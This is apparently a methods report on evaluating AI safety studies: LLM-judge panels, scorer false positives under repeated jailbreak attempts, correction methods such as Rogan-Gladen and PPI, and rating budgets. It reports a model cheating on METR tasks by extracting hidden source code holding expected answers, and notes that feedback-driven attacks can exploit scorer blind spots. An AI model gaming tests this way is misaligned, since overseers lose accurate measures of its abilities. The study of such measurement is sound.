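*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer judges. The test data included 300 pairs of responses from a safety dataset, and the judges had to pick the response in each pair that people preferred.

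| Panel | Judges | Equivalent independent judges | Average accuracy of one judge | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | 10 | 3.0 | 63% | 66% |
| Gemini models | 3 | 1.8 | 65% | 65% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 1.4 | 71% | 68% |
| Six frontier and five open-weight models | 11 | 3.1 | 67% | 71% |

The three strongest judges came from different companies, yet they shared so many errors that their vote was no more accurate than one of them alone. Adding weaker open-weight models made the panel's errors more varied, but the vote of all eleven judges only matched the average accuracy of the top three. With 300 pairs, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points.

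A panel can still be worthwhile. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels for online shops, 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to only 2.6 independent judges, but the panel beat every individual member. Errors correlated more strongly within a model family (0.53) than between families (0.34), so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant built their best panel from three judges that did well individually, including two with opposite biases about the order of responses. The panel greatly reduced the effects of order and apologies but did not remove them.

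Panels therefore help most when the judges are about equally accurate and make different mistakes, and least when one judge is much better than the rest or all of them share a bias. A team can check which case applies by running the panel and each judge on the same human-labelled responses.

Adding judges to a panel also doesn't increase a study's sample size, so ten judges scoring 100 responses still give a sample of 100. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' simulated comparisons, a difference was statistically significant when each vote counted as a separate observation but not when each pair of responses counted once.

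### Many attempts at the same request

Attack studies often send the same request many times and count the attack as a success if the scorer flags any response. More attempts therefore make a false success more likely. If the scorer wrongly flags a share f of harmless responses, and its errors are independent, the chance that it wrongly flags at least one of k harmless responses is 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

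| False-positive rate | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% | over 99.9% |

If a scorer has a false-positive rate of 1%, a model that refused every request would appear to fail on 63% of them after 100 attempts at each. One attack in *A Coin Flip for Safety* used up to 10,000 attempts per request. A validation on 100 responses would find no false positives about a third of the time, so it could easily miss this error rate.

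A scorer usually makes similar errors on the same request, which makes the problem smaller. Suppose that for one request in ten, the scorer wrongly flags 10% of responses, and that it makes no errors on the rest. Its overall false-positive rate is still 1%, but only about 10% of requests will have at least one false hit after 100 attempts.

Attacks that use a scorer's feedback to improve their prompts can cause more scoring errors, because the improved prompts may exploit the scorer's mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, JailJudge's lowest result on the Llama model, 0.48, was for an attack that used such feedback. Its highest, 0.64, was for a version of the same attack without it. A developer can accidentally exploit a scorer's mistakes too, by testing many versions of a model and keeping the one with the lowest measured rate of harmful responses. That version may just produce harmful responses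 that the scorer misses.

Repeated attempts at an attack don't always inflate the results. For *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), two people checked 400 responses that StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful. False positives often affected the results of repeated attempts less than those of single attempts. Most successful runs contained several harmful responses, so one false positive didn't change the outcome.

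The number of flagged responses per request is therefore worth reporting. People confirmed 22% of flagged responses in the audit, so at that rate a request with one flagged response has a 22% chance of being a real success. If the errors are independent, the chance is 71% with five flagged responses and 92% with ten. Multiplying the success rate by the 22% precision would therefore underestimate success on requests with many flagged responses.

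To get a reliable figure, people can read the flagged responses to each request until they confirm one. Assuming 120 requests have at least one flagged response and people read an average of three for each, this takes 30 hours at five minutes per response and costs $1,800 at $60 an hour. Raters also make mistakes, and reading more responses per request gives them more chances to confirm one wrongly, so a second person should check the confirmed responses.

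### Deciding what counts as success

A scorer can apply its rule correctly and still give a disputed result when nobody has settled what the rule should be. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, had this problem when it measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time.

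GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. A program that checks only the final answer would mark this as correct.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
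|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. METR considers none of them a robust measurement. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

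Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model solves tasks within the rules. This can underestimate its ability, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model gets a passing result by any means, which could interest a team that studies security but is a poor measure of software engineering skill.

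People have to decide what question a scorer should answer before anyone can test it, because the reference labels depend on that decision. They should also write down borderline cases, such as a model that finds the answer by accident and then does the work anyway. METR could reclassify only the cheating it detected, so any cheating it missed would still count as success.

### When to collect new human labels

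A team should check its scorer again whenever the responses or the scorer change. The table lists the four most common changes and a first check for each.

| Change | Why the old validation may not apply | First check |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Its style and its rate of harmful responses may differ | Rate a random sample of its flagged and unflagged responses |
| New attack | Responses may mix refusal with help, or exploit the scorer's errors | Rate flagged responses from each combination of model and attack |
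| New topic | Judges may apply a different standard or lack the knowledge | Have someone who knows the subject rate a sample |
| New scorer version or prompt | The errors may have moved | Run it on the responses that people have already labelled |

The last change is the cheapest to check because the old human labels are still valid. Small differences between the old and new versions may mean nothing, since three of the judges Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested changed 3 to 6% of their verdicts when rerun unchanged. If the two versions disagree on 200 of a study's 5,000 responses, people can label those 200 in 17 hours and find out which version is right more often. Labelling only the disagreements won't reveal errors the versions share. If the team wrote the new prompt while looking at the labelled responses, it needs new labelled responses for a fair test.

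Providers can also update the model behind a scorer without changing its name. Running the scorer on the same 100 labelled responses every week costs very little and would expose a large change in its scoring. Other warning signs are a sudden jump in the share of flagged responses, longer or differently formatted responses, and more responses that the scorer can't process. Agreement between scorers doesn't rule out a problem, because the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* were nearly unanimous on some requests and still consistently wrong.

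To detect a fall in a scorer's precision from 80% to 60% with 80% power, a team needs human labels for 79 flagged responses from before the change and 79 from after. Rating the new ones takes 6.6 hours and costs $395 at $60 an hour. Rating 150 unflagged responses as well, to look for missed harms, brings the total to 19 hours and $1,145. A study with three models and four attacks has 12 combinations, and checking all of them this thoroughly would cost about $13,700.

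A cheaper plan is to start by rating 20 flagged responses from each combination, which takes 20 hours and costs $1,200. If the true precision is 80%, each estimate has a margin of error of about 18 points, which is precise enough to find the combinations where the scorer has failed badly. The team can then spend the rest of its rating budget on those combinations and on a random sample of the responses that the scorer passed.

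## How much human rating can be saved by combining it with automated scores?

The human ratings that a team collects to check a scorer can also correct the scorer's results. Even a good scorer needs correcting. Suppose an LLM judge has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.9, and 250 of a model's 5,000 responses (5%) are harmful. The judge flags 225 of the harmful responses and 475 of the 4,750 harmless ones, so it reports a harmful rate of 14%. Scoring more responses would not bring that figure closer to 5%, because the error comes from the judge and not from chance.

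The size of the bias depends on the true rate. If half of the responses were harmful, the judge's two kinds of error would cancel out and it would report 50%. The judge makes safe models look less safe than they are and shrinks the differences between models. It would report true rates of 5% and 10% as 14% and 18%.

### Correcting the rate with sensitivity and specificity

The reported rate is the share of responses that are harmful and flagged plus the share that are harmless and flagged:

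reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.14 + 0.9 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.04/0.8 = 5%. But a team has to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set of responses that both people and the judge have labelled. Small errors in these estimates matter a lot when the behaviour is rare. If the calibration set put the specificity at 0.92 instead of 0.9, the corrected rate would be 7.3%, and at 0.88 it would be 2.6%.

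Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a variance that includes this uncertainty. Write θ for the true rate, p for the reported rate, q₁ for sensitivity and q₀ for specificity. If the judge labels n responses, and the calibration set has m₁ harmful and m₀ harmless ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁]/(q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

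Only the first term shrinks as the judge labels more responses. The other two depend on how many responses people have labelled. Dividing by the denominator, which is 0.64 here, makes all three terms larger, and a worse judge makes the denominator smaller.

With 5,000 automated labels and a calibration set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless responses, the corrected estimate of 5% has a margin of error of about 7 points. If people rated 200 randomly chosen responses and the team ignored the judge, the margin would be about 3 points, so using the judge makes the estimate less precise here. Finding 100 harmful responses at a 5% rate would also mean rating about 2,000 random ones, and those ratings alone would give a margin of 1 point.

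Dividing the calibration set unevenly between harmless and harmful responses narrows the margin somewhat. Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling about ten responses of each kind, then using the judge's apparent error rates to decide how to divide the rest. In this example the best division is 190 harmless responses and 10 harmful ones, about what a random sample of 200 would contain anyway. The margin falls to 5.3 points, which is still wider than with human ratings alone.

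The correction does badly here because it uses the human labels only to measure the judge's errors. A random sample of 200 with 10 harmful responses is direct evidence that the rate is about 5%, but the Rogan-Gladen formula doesn't use that evidence. Lee and colleagues' results imply that, with a large random calibration set and unlimited automated labels, a judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 beats human-only rating when the true rate is between 17% and 83%. If both figures are below about 0.85, the judge never beats human-only rating. At a true rate of 5%, both would have to be about 0.96 for it to do so.

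They also checked seven LLM judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. None was accurate enough to beat human-only rating, although stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, another comparison of chatbot answers, the much cheaper GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough. Whether an LLM judge saves or wastes human work can therefore depend on the task.

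### Prediction-powered inference

Statisticians introduced prediction-powered inference (PPI) in 2023. It measures the average gap between people and the scorer, without estimating sensitivity or specificity:

1. The scorer labels every response, and the team calculates the average.
2. People rate a random subset.
3. For each response in the subset, the team subtracts the scorer's label from the human one and averages these gaps.
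4. The team adds the average gap to the scorer's average from step 1.

Suppose the judge flags 14% of the 5,000 responses. In a random subset of 200, people find 7 harmful responses (3.5%), while the judge flags 24 (12%). The human rate is 8.5 points below the judge's, so the PPI estimate is 14% − 8.5% = 5.5%. This is higher than 3.5% because the judge flagged a smaller share of the subset than of the full set, which suggests that the subset also contained too few harmful responses.

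The adjustment from 3.5% to 5.5% is too large, though. About 32% of the responses this judge flags are harmful, compared with 0.6% of those it passes, so a shortfall of two percentage points in flags implies a shortfall of only about 0.6 points in harmful responses. A refined version called PPI++ multiplies the adjustment by a weight, here 0.32, which gives 3.5% + 0.32 × (14% − 12%) = 4.1%. A useless scorer would get a weight of zero, leaving the human average unchanged.

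The table compares the methods for 5,000 automated labels, 200 random human ratings and a judge whose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9. The margins come from the variance formulas and assume that the team knows the best weight.

| Method | Margin at a true rate of 5% | Margin at a true rate of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| People only | ±3.0 points | ±6.9 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±5.3 points | ±5.5 points |
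| PPI | ±4.2 points | ±4.5 points |
| PPI++ | ±2.6 points | ±4.3 points |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in large samples PPI always has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen. They also show that PPI++ with the best weight uses all the information in yes-or-no labels of this kind. Improving on the last row of the table would therefore require extra information about the responses or a different way of choosing which ones people rate.

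### How many human ratings a study still needs

Kim turns this reasoning into a formula for planning a study. A team first works out how many human ratings it would need without a scorer, n\*. If it then collects N automated scores, and R² is the squared correlation between the human ratings and what the automated scores predict, the number of human ratings it still needs is

n = n\* × (1 − R²)/(1 − R² × n\*/N)

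With 2,000 automated scores and an R² of 0.7, a study needs 65 human ratings to match the precision of 200 human ratings alone (200 × 0.3/(1 − 0.07) = 64.5). With only 400 automated scores, it needs 93. Adding more automated scores brings the number closer to 200 × 0.3 = 60 but never below it, because the scores leave 30% of the variance in human ratings unexplained, and only human ratings can provide that information.

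Disagreement between raters also limits the savings. If a single rater has a reliability of 0.4, even an automated scorer that perfectly reproduced the average opinion of all raters would have a squared correlation of only 0.4 with one rater's scores. At least 120 of the 200 human ratings would still be necessary. Vague criteria therefore increase the number of human ratings needed and also make automated scores less useful for replacing them.

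A team has to estimate R² from a pilot, and a small pilot gives only a rough estimate. If a pilot of 50 responses finds an R² of 0.7, the 95% interval runs from about 0.53 to 0.82, assuming roughly bell-shaped scores. The study could then need anywhere from 40 to 100 human ratings. If the team plans for 65 and the true R² is 0.53, the margin of error will be wider than it wanted, but the study's estimate will not be biased, because people rated a random subset.

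### Why rare behaviours save less

The squared correlation depends on how common the behaviour is as well as on how accurate the scorer is. For yes-or-no labels, it equals

θ(1 − θ) × (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²/[p(1 − p)]

The table applies this to the same judge at different true rates. The last column shows how many human ratings, combined with 2,000 automated scores, are needed to match the precision of 200 human ratings alone.

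| True rate | Rate the judge reports | Squared correlation | Human ratings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.64 | 77 |
| 20% | 26% | 0.53 | 99 |
| 10% | 18% | 0.39 | 127 |
| 5% | 14% | 0.25 | 154 |
| 1% | 10.8% | 0.07 | 189 |

When 50% of responses are harmful, the judge replaces more than 60% of the human ratings. When 1% are harmful, it replaces about 5%, because nearly all the responses it flags are harmless, so its flags are little help in identifying the harmful ones. A pilot on a balanced set of responses would give an R² of 0.64, and a team that used this figure to plan a study of a safe model would collect only half the ratings it needed.

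For rare behaviours, improving the judge's specificity saves far more human rating than improving its sensitivity. At a 5% rate, raising the judge's sensitivity from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the squared correlation from 0.25 to 0.30. Raising its specificity to 0.99 instead increases it to 0.73, which reduces the human ratings needed from 154 to 59. A team with a limited budget for improving its judge's prompt should therefore reduce false positives first.

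### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) found in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased method can cut the number of human ratings needed by more than half. A study that needed 200 ratings would still need at least 100. This limit seems to rule out savings as large as Kim's.

The proof assumes that labels are yes-or-no, that the team picks the items for human rating completely at random, and that the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the model succeeds. Under these conditions, the squared correlation, R², cannot exceed 0.5. Adding the judge multiplies the effective number of human ratings by at most 1/(1 − R²), so it can at most double that number.

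In a safety study, the model succeeds when its response is safe, so a model with a harmful rate of 5% scores 95%. A judge that labels 90% of responses correctly is less accurate than this model, so the limit applies, and the squared correlation of 0.25 is well below 0.5. If half of the responses are harmful, the model scores 50%. The same judge is then much more accurate than the model, so the limit doesn't apply, and the squared correlation is 0.64.

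By the same logic, Kim's example of 0.7 is possible only if the judge makes fewer mistakes than the model does. Dorner and colleagues extend the result to such judges. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from two to four, which would allow a team to save up to three quarters of the human ratings. Before hiring anyone, the team can check this by comparing the judge's overall error rate with the rate of the behaviour being counted. If the judge errs more often than the behaviour occurs, the team will still need at least half of the human ratings.

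The assumption about accuracy fits some tasks better than others. Marking a hard exam answer without a key takes similar knowledge to answering the question, so a new model may well be better than any available judge. Judging can be much easier than performing the task if the judge has a good answer guide, or if a developer has enough labelled data to train a specialised scorer. In those cases, larger savings are possible even on the newest models.

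### Savings in practice

Most of the measured savings are modest. Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible factor for several judges on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on MT-Bench, which compares chatbot answers. It stayed below two except when leading models of the time judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. In another test on MMLU, they replaced the yes-or-no labels with the probability that the judge, Llama 3.1 405B, assigned to the evaluated model's answer. This improved the factor, but it stayed below two for models about as good as the judge.

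Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*. Eight models judged one another's answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, giving 56 pairs of judge and evaluated model. Adding the judge's scores reduced the number of human labels needed for only 6 pairs, and for none on a test with images. The best result came from GPT-5.5 judging Llama 3.1 8B, where each human label was worth 1.45 labels from rating by people alone. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but each human label was worth only 0.25, so using that judge would have quadrupled the number of human labels needed.

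These results are partly due to the method. Choi and colleagues used the Rogan-Gladen correction, which can do worse than human ratings alone. PPI++ with a well-chosen weight would have reduced the judge's influence. They also left out the cost of finding enough correct and incorrect answers for the calibration set, and including it would make the savings smaller.

A judge also costs money to run. For the six pairs that saved labels, Choi and colleagues calculated the cost per human label above which using the judge saves money, which ranged from $0.09 to $21.55. A five-minute rating by an expert at $100 an hour costs $8.33, so the judge would have saved money in five of the six pairs.

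PPI does not always help either. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared LLM judges with workers' ratings of AI output on occupational tasks. The combined estimates typically varied as much as estimates from human ratings alone (the median ratio of their standard deviations was 1.00), and their confidence intervals were wider at every budget. Recalibrating the judges' scores removed nearly all of their average bias. But predicting the same constant for every response gave similarly small overall errors, so the improvement doesn't show that the judges could tell good responses from bad ones.

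### Choosing which responses people rate

In the designs described so far, people rate a completely random subset of responses. Teams can often do better with stratified sampling, which means dividing the responses into groups and rating a different share of each. The estimate stays unbiased as long as the team samples at random within each group and weights the groups by their true sizes.

Kim considers 1,000 responses in two equal groups, with an R² of 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second. To match the precision of 200 human ratings, the best plan has people rate 33 responses from the first group and 61 from the second, a total of 94. Rating the same share of both groups would take 102 by the same formula. The largest saving over equal shares in Kim's cases was 12.9%, when the R² values were 0.8 and 0.1. With 0.6 and 0.3 it was barely 2%. A poor split can waste many more ratings than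 the best plan saves. Rating 150 responses from the first group and 45 from the second gives the same precision as the best plan but takes about twice as many ratings.

When a behaviour is rare, it is more useful to divide the responses by the judge's verdict. In the example with a true rate of 5%, the judge flags 700 responses, of which 225 are harmful, and passes 4,300, of which 25 are harmful. 200 human ratings are best split evenly between the two groups. The margin of error is then about 1.8 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for PPI++ on a random subset and 3.0 for human ratings alone. Matching this with human ratings alone would take about 540 randomly chosen responses. The factor-of-two limit doesn't apply here because it assumes that every response is equally likely to go to a human rater.

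The main uncertainty is in the group of responses that the judge passed. A sample of 100 from this group contains no harmful responses 56% of the time. In that case, by the rule of three, up to 3% of the group could still be harmful, which would add 2.6 percentage points to the overall rate. The team can lower this limit by rating fewer flagged responses and more passed ones.

Evaluators can also group responses by how confident the evaluated model was. Choi and colleagues simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro questions, using 200 human labels. When they sampled each confidence group in proportion to its size, the typical error was 2.5 percentage points, slightly better than the 2.8 that simple random sampling would give. When they gave every group the same number of labels, the error rose to 4.6 points, because most answers were in one or two groups but the small groups received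 just as many labels. The model's confidence was poorly calibrated, but this didn't bias the results because they used confidence only to form the groups.

### Google DeepMind's cost-optimal policies

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, a study from Google DeepMind and the University of California, Berkeley, include the price of each kind of rating. Let c_A be the cost of an automated score, c_H the cost of a human rating, V the variance of the human ratings and M the average squared difference between the two. If people rate a random share of the responses, the best share is

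√[(c_A/c_H) × M/(V − M)]

Suppose an automated score costs half a cent and a human rating costs $5. At a true rate of 50%, M is 0.10 for the example judge and V is 0.25, so people should rate 2.6% of the responses, or about one in 39. If each response is expensive to produce, as with long agent runs, c_A should include that cost, and the share that people should rate will be higher.

The formula no longer works when M is close to V or larger, and people should then rate every response. This happens at a true rate of 5%, where V is only 0.0475. The team can fix this by replacing the judge's labels with probabilities of 0.32 for flagged responses and 0.006 for the rest. This lowers M to 0.036, and the best share for people to rate becomes 5.4%.

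In the active version of Angelopoulos and colleagues' method, a response's chance of going to a human rater depends on how likely the scorer is to be wrong about it. The best chance is proportional to the square root of the scorer's expected squared error, capped at 100%. If a judge mislabels 20% of ambiguous refusals and 1% of direct ones, people should rate ambiguous refusals about 4.5 times as often as direct ones (the square root of 20). The team then divides each difference between the human and automated scores by the response's chance of being rated, which keeps the estimate unbiased. Angelopoulos and colleagues find that the active version helps most when some responses are much harder to score than others.

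A team has to know where its scorer makes mistakes to use this method well, but at the start of a study it has few human ratings to learn from. Scorers can also be wrong with high confidence. If a judge labels the phishing reply a refusal with high confidence, the reply might have only a 1% chance of being sent to a human rater. If it is sent, the correction counts as 100 responses, which raises the estimated harmful rate in a study of 5,000 by 2 percentage points. Giving every response at least a 5% chance would limit the jump to 0.4 points, but people would have to rate more easy responses.

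### Reusing old ratings on a new model

A team would save the most human rating if it could reuse old ratings to correct the scores of every new model. Lee and colleagues argue that Rogan-Gladen allows this and PPI doesn't. They reason that the average gap between human and judge ratings changes whenever the true rate changes, while the judge's sensitivity and specificity may stay the same. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends nearly the opposite, because a judge's sensitivity and specificity often differ between the models it scores.

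Both arguments are mathematically sound, as an example shows. Suppose the old ratings come from a model with a harmful rate of 20%, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.9 on that model's responses. The new model's true harmful rate is 5%. The table shows each method's average result if the judge's error rates stay the same, and if its specificity falls to 0.85 on the new model's responses.

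| Method | Same error rates | Specificity falls to 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 14.0% | 18.8% |
| PPI with old ratings | 8.0% | 12.8% |
| Rogan-Gladen with old ratings | 5.0% | 10.9% |
| PPI with new ratings | 5.0% | 5.0% |

The Rogan-Gladen estimate is correct in the first case and more than twice the true value in the second. Fiedler shows that the bias grows as Youden's J (sensitivity + specificity − 1) shrinks. J is 0.8 for the example judge and 0 for a judge that guesses. In a simulation with a J of 0.3, comparing two models by their Rogan-Gladen estimates was less accurate than comparing them by raw judge scores when J differed enough between the models.

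Sharing ratings across models can also reverse a result. In a test on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, one judge had a J of 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's. A correction that used shared ratings ranked the better model as worse, with high confidence.

Fiedler suggests checking whether J is the same for both models before sharing ratings, but the check needs new human ratings for each model, which reduces the saving. It also detects only large changes. With 100 harmful and 100 harmless responses for each model, the difference in J has a margin of error of about 12 points. The fall in specificity in the table lowers J by only 5 points, so the check would usually miss it.

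Fiedler's advice suits safety studies because earlier evidence indicates that judges' accuracy varies with the model and the attack. A team should rate a new random subset for each model and use PPI++. Reusing old ratings with Rogan-Gladen is reasonable for a quick check during development, or for a new batch of responses from the same model to similar requests.

### Small samples and significance tests

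Many studies have only a few dozen human ratings. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) adapts nine common significance tests to such studies, using PPI to correct for the LLM judge's bias. The accompanying Python package, evalstats, chooses a test automatically and does not report corrected results when there are fewer than 15 human labels.

The paper also warns against running ordinary significance tests on raw judge scores, even when the judge agrees well with people. Suppose two models are equally good, but the judge scores one 0.1 points higher because its answers are longer. If scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference is statistically significant with 1,000 automated scores per model. Collecting more scores makes the false result look more certain. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, Arawjo found that the risk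 of a false positive was highest when agreement was "almost perfect".

In one of the paper's demonstrations, a real automated judge had substantial agreement with people but still produced a highly statistically significant difference where none existed. The usual precautions, including combining several judges and having two people score a random subset, did not prevent this. Researchers can fix the problem with the human scores from that subset, but only if they use them to correct the statistical test, not just to report agreement with the judge.

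Arawjo suggests that a judge is worth using if its squared correlation with human ratings is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. By that rule, the example judge is worth using at a true rate of 20%, borderline at 10% and 5%, and too poor to use at 1%. A judge at the 0.2 threshold saves at most 20% of the human ratings, and a small study could easily lose that much through errors in estimating the PPI++ weight.

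The minimum of 15 labels is too low for rare behaviours. If 5% of responses are harmful, a random sample of 15 will contain none of them 46% of the time. The team would then have no evidence about what the judge misses and no way to estimate a sensible weight.

### Errors in the human labels

PPI and Rogan-Gladen both assume the human labels are correct. If the raters make mistakes, having the judge score more responses only brings the corrected rate closer to the rate the raters would have reported. Choi and colleagues analyze the effect of these mistakes by treating people as another imperfect scorer.

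Suppose raters catch 90% of harmful responses and wrongly label 5% of harmless ones as harmful. If 5% of responses are actually harmful, the raters would report a rate of 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.3%, and PPI would adjust the judge's estimate from 14% to 9.3%.

These errors also make the judge look worse than it is. About half of the responses these raters call harmful are harmless, so even a perfect judge would appear to have a sensitivity of about 49%. A team might then replace a good judge or spend weeks rewriting its prompt.

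If the team knows the raters' error rates, it can apply the Rogan-Gladen formula to the raters themselves, which gives (0.0925 − 0.05)/(0.9 − 0.05) = 5%. This raises the margin of error for 200 human ratings from 3.0 to 4.7 points. If the team has to estimate those error rates from 100 harmful and 100 harmless responses whose labels experts have settled beyond doubt, the margin rises to 6.7 points. Collecting more ordinary ratings could never bring it below about 4.8 points, because the team would still be uncertain about the raters' error rates.

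Choi and colleagues also show how to separate the judge's errors from the raters', but only if the two sets of errors are independent. They often won't be, since replies like the phishing one can mislead both the judge and the raters in the same way. If nobody knows how reliable the raters are, the team can't determine the true rate from a single rating of each response. It needs repeat ratings or a more qualified person to settle some of the labels.

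A quicker remedy for rare behaviours is to have a second person check every response that the first rater called harmful. In a random subset of 200, that would be about 19 responses, or an hour and a half of work at five minutes each. If the second rater has the same error rates and makes mistakes independently, counting only responses that both call harmful lowers the average reported rate from 9.3% to 4.3%. This is slightly below the true 5% because each rater misses some harmful responses, but the second check removes most of the error and adds less than a tenth to the original rating time.

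## How is the budget and staffing of a whole study worked out?

Ratings are only part of what a study costs. Somebody also has to recruit and train the raters, settle their disagreements and, if the study uses an automated scorer, build and run it:

budget = N × K × (t/60) × w + recruitment and coordination + training + adjudication + scorer set-up + scorer running cost + reserve

N is the number of responses that people rate, K the number of ratings per response, t the minutes per rating and w the hourly cost of a rater, including fees. In adjudication, another person settles disagreements. The reserve pays for relabelling if a rater drops out or the rubric changes halfway. If raters make two kinds of judgement, the team should calculate the ratings term separately for each, because the minutes and pay will differ.

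Suppose a team gives the same 500 prompts to two models and collects 1,000 responses. Each response needs a refusal label and a score for the quality of its reasoning. The minutes, pay rates and percentages in this example are assumptions.

### What a paid pilot supplies

The team knows how many responses it has but must measure most of the other quantities. It can run a pilot on 50 random responses, 25 from each model. Two reasoning scores per response, at six minutes each and $60 an hour, cost $600. Three crowd labels for refusal per response, at one minute each and $16 an hour, add $40.

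The pilot should include everyone the team plans to hire, since one fast reader could make the task look cheaper than it is. If rating times have a standard deviation of five minutes, 100 ratings give the average to within about one minute, which still leaves an uncertainty of about $1,000 on a $6,000 rating budget.

To budget for hourly pay, the team needs the mean completion time. *SafeTutors* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI tutors, based its pay for crowd workers on the median, which describes a typical worker but underestimates the total hours if a few responses take very long.

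The team should also include time spent on responses that raters gave up on. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* criticises the human times behind METR's time horizons because METR averaged only the successful attempts. Participants could drop tasks they weren't making progress on, so the contributor expects the times to be somewhat too low. For the contributor's own task, METR relied mainly on the hours reported by a tester, and both the tester and the contributor earned more for higher hours. The contributor reported the hours honestly, but a timer in the rating software would make self-reported hours unnecessary.

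The team can use the same 50 responses to measure how often raters disagree and how well the automated scorer predicts their ratings. If the main study will average two reasoning scores, the team should compare the scorer with that average. If the squared correlation in the pilot is 0.5, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.29 to 0.68.

### The cost of the ratings

For reasoning, the team wants the precision of 500 human-scored responses, or 250 per model. With two raters per response, the scoring takes 100 hours and costs $6,000. If an LLM judge scores all 1,000 responses and its scores have a squared correlation of 0.5 with the human scores, the team needs only 333 human-scored responses by Kim's formula. Scoring those takes about 67 hours and costs $4,000. At the two ends of the pilot's interval for the correlation, the team would need 244 or 417 human-scored responses, which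 would cost $2,900 or $5,000.

Refusal labels are much cheaper. Three crowd ratings of each of the 1,000 responses take 50 hours and cost $800. If an automated scorer flags 200 responses as possible compliance, people could rate only those and a random 100 of the other 800, which takes 15 hours and costs $240.

The cheaper plan is also less informative. Even if the 100 sampled unflagged responses contain no compliance, the upper limit under the rule of three is about 24 missed cases among the 800, or 2.4% of all responses. Each model has only 50 responses in the sample, so the limit for a single model is nearly 5% of its responses. Most teams would do better to spend the extra $560 and have people label everything, unless the material is too hazardous for a crowd platform.

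### What an LLM judge costs to run

Providers charge for LLM judges by the token, with separate prices for the text a model reads and the text it writes. Erol and colleagues calculate the cost of a call as

input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens in November 2026. Sonnet 5.5 costs half as much, and the small Haiku 5.5 costs $0.10 and $0.50. OpenAI charges $10 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra, its most expensive flagship model. The table gives the cost of scoring 1,000 responses once, assuming a rubric of 1,500 tokens and a judge that writes 300, 1,000 or 2,000 tokens per response, depending on the response's length.

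| Response | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer (500 tokens) | $0.35 | $7 | $14 | $35 |
| Reasoning trace (8,500 tokens) | $1.50 | $30 | $60 | $150 |
| Agent transcript (100,000 tokens) | $56 | $223 | $446 | $1,115 |

Haiku's cost rises steeply for transcripts because its prices are five times higher for prompts over 100,000 tokens, and adding the rubric puts these prompts just over that limit. Trimming each prompt to slightly under 100,000 tokens would lower the cost from $56 to about $11. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a similar surcharge for prompts over 272,000 tokens. Both companies halve their prices for batch jobs, which suit scoring because the results are rarely urgent.

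Judges that reason before they answer can cost much more, because the provider bills the reasoning as output. If Opus wrote 10,000 tokens for each reasoning trace it scored instead of 1,000, scoring 1,000 traces would cost $240 instead of $60.

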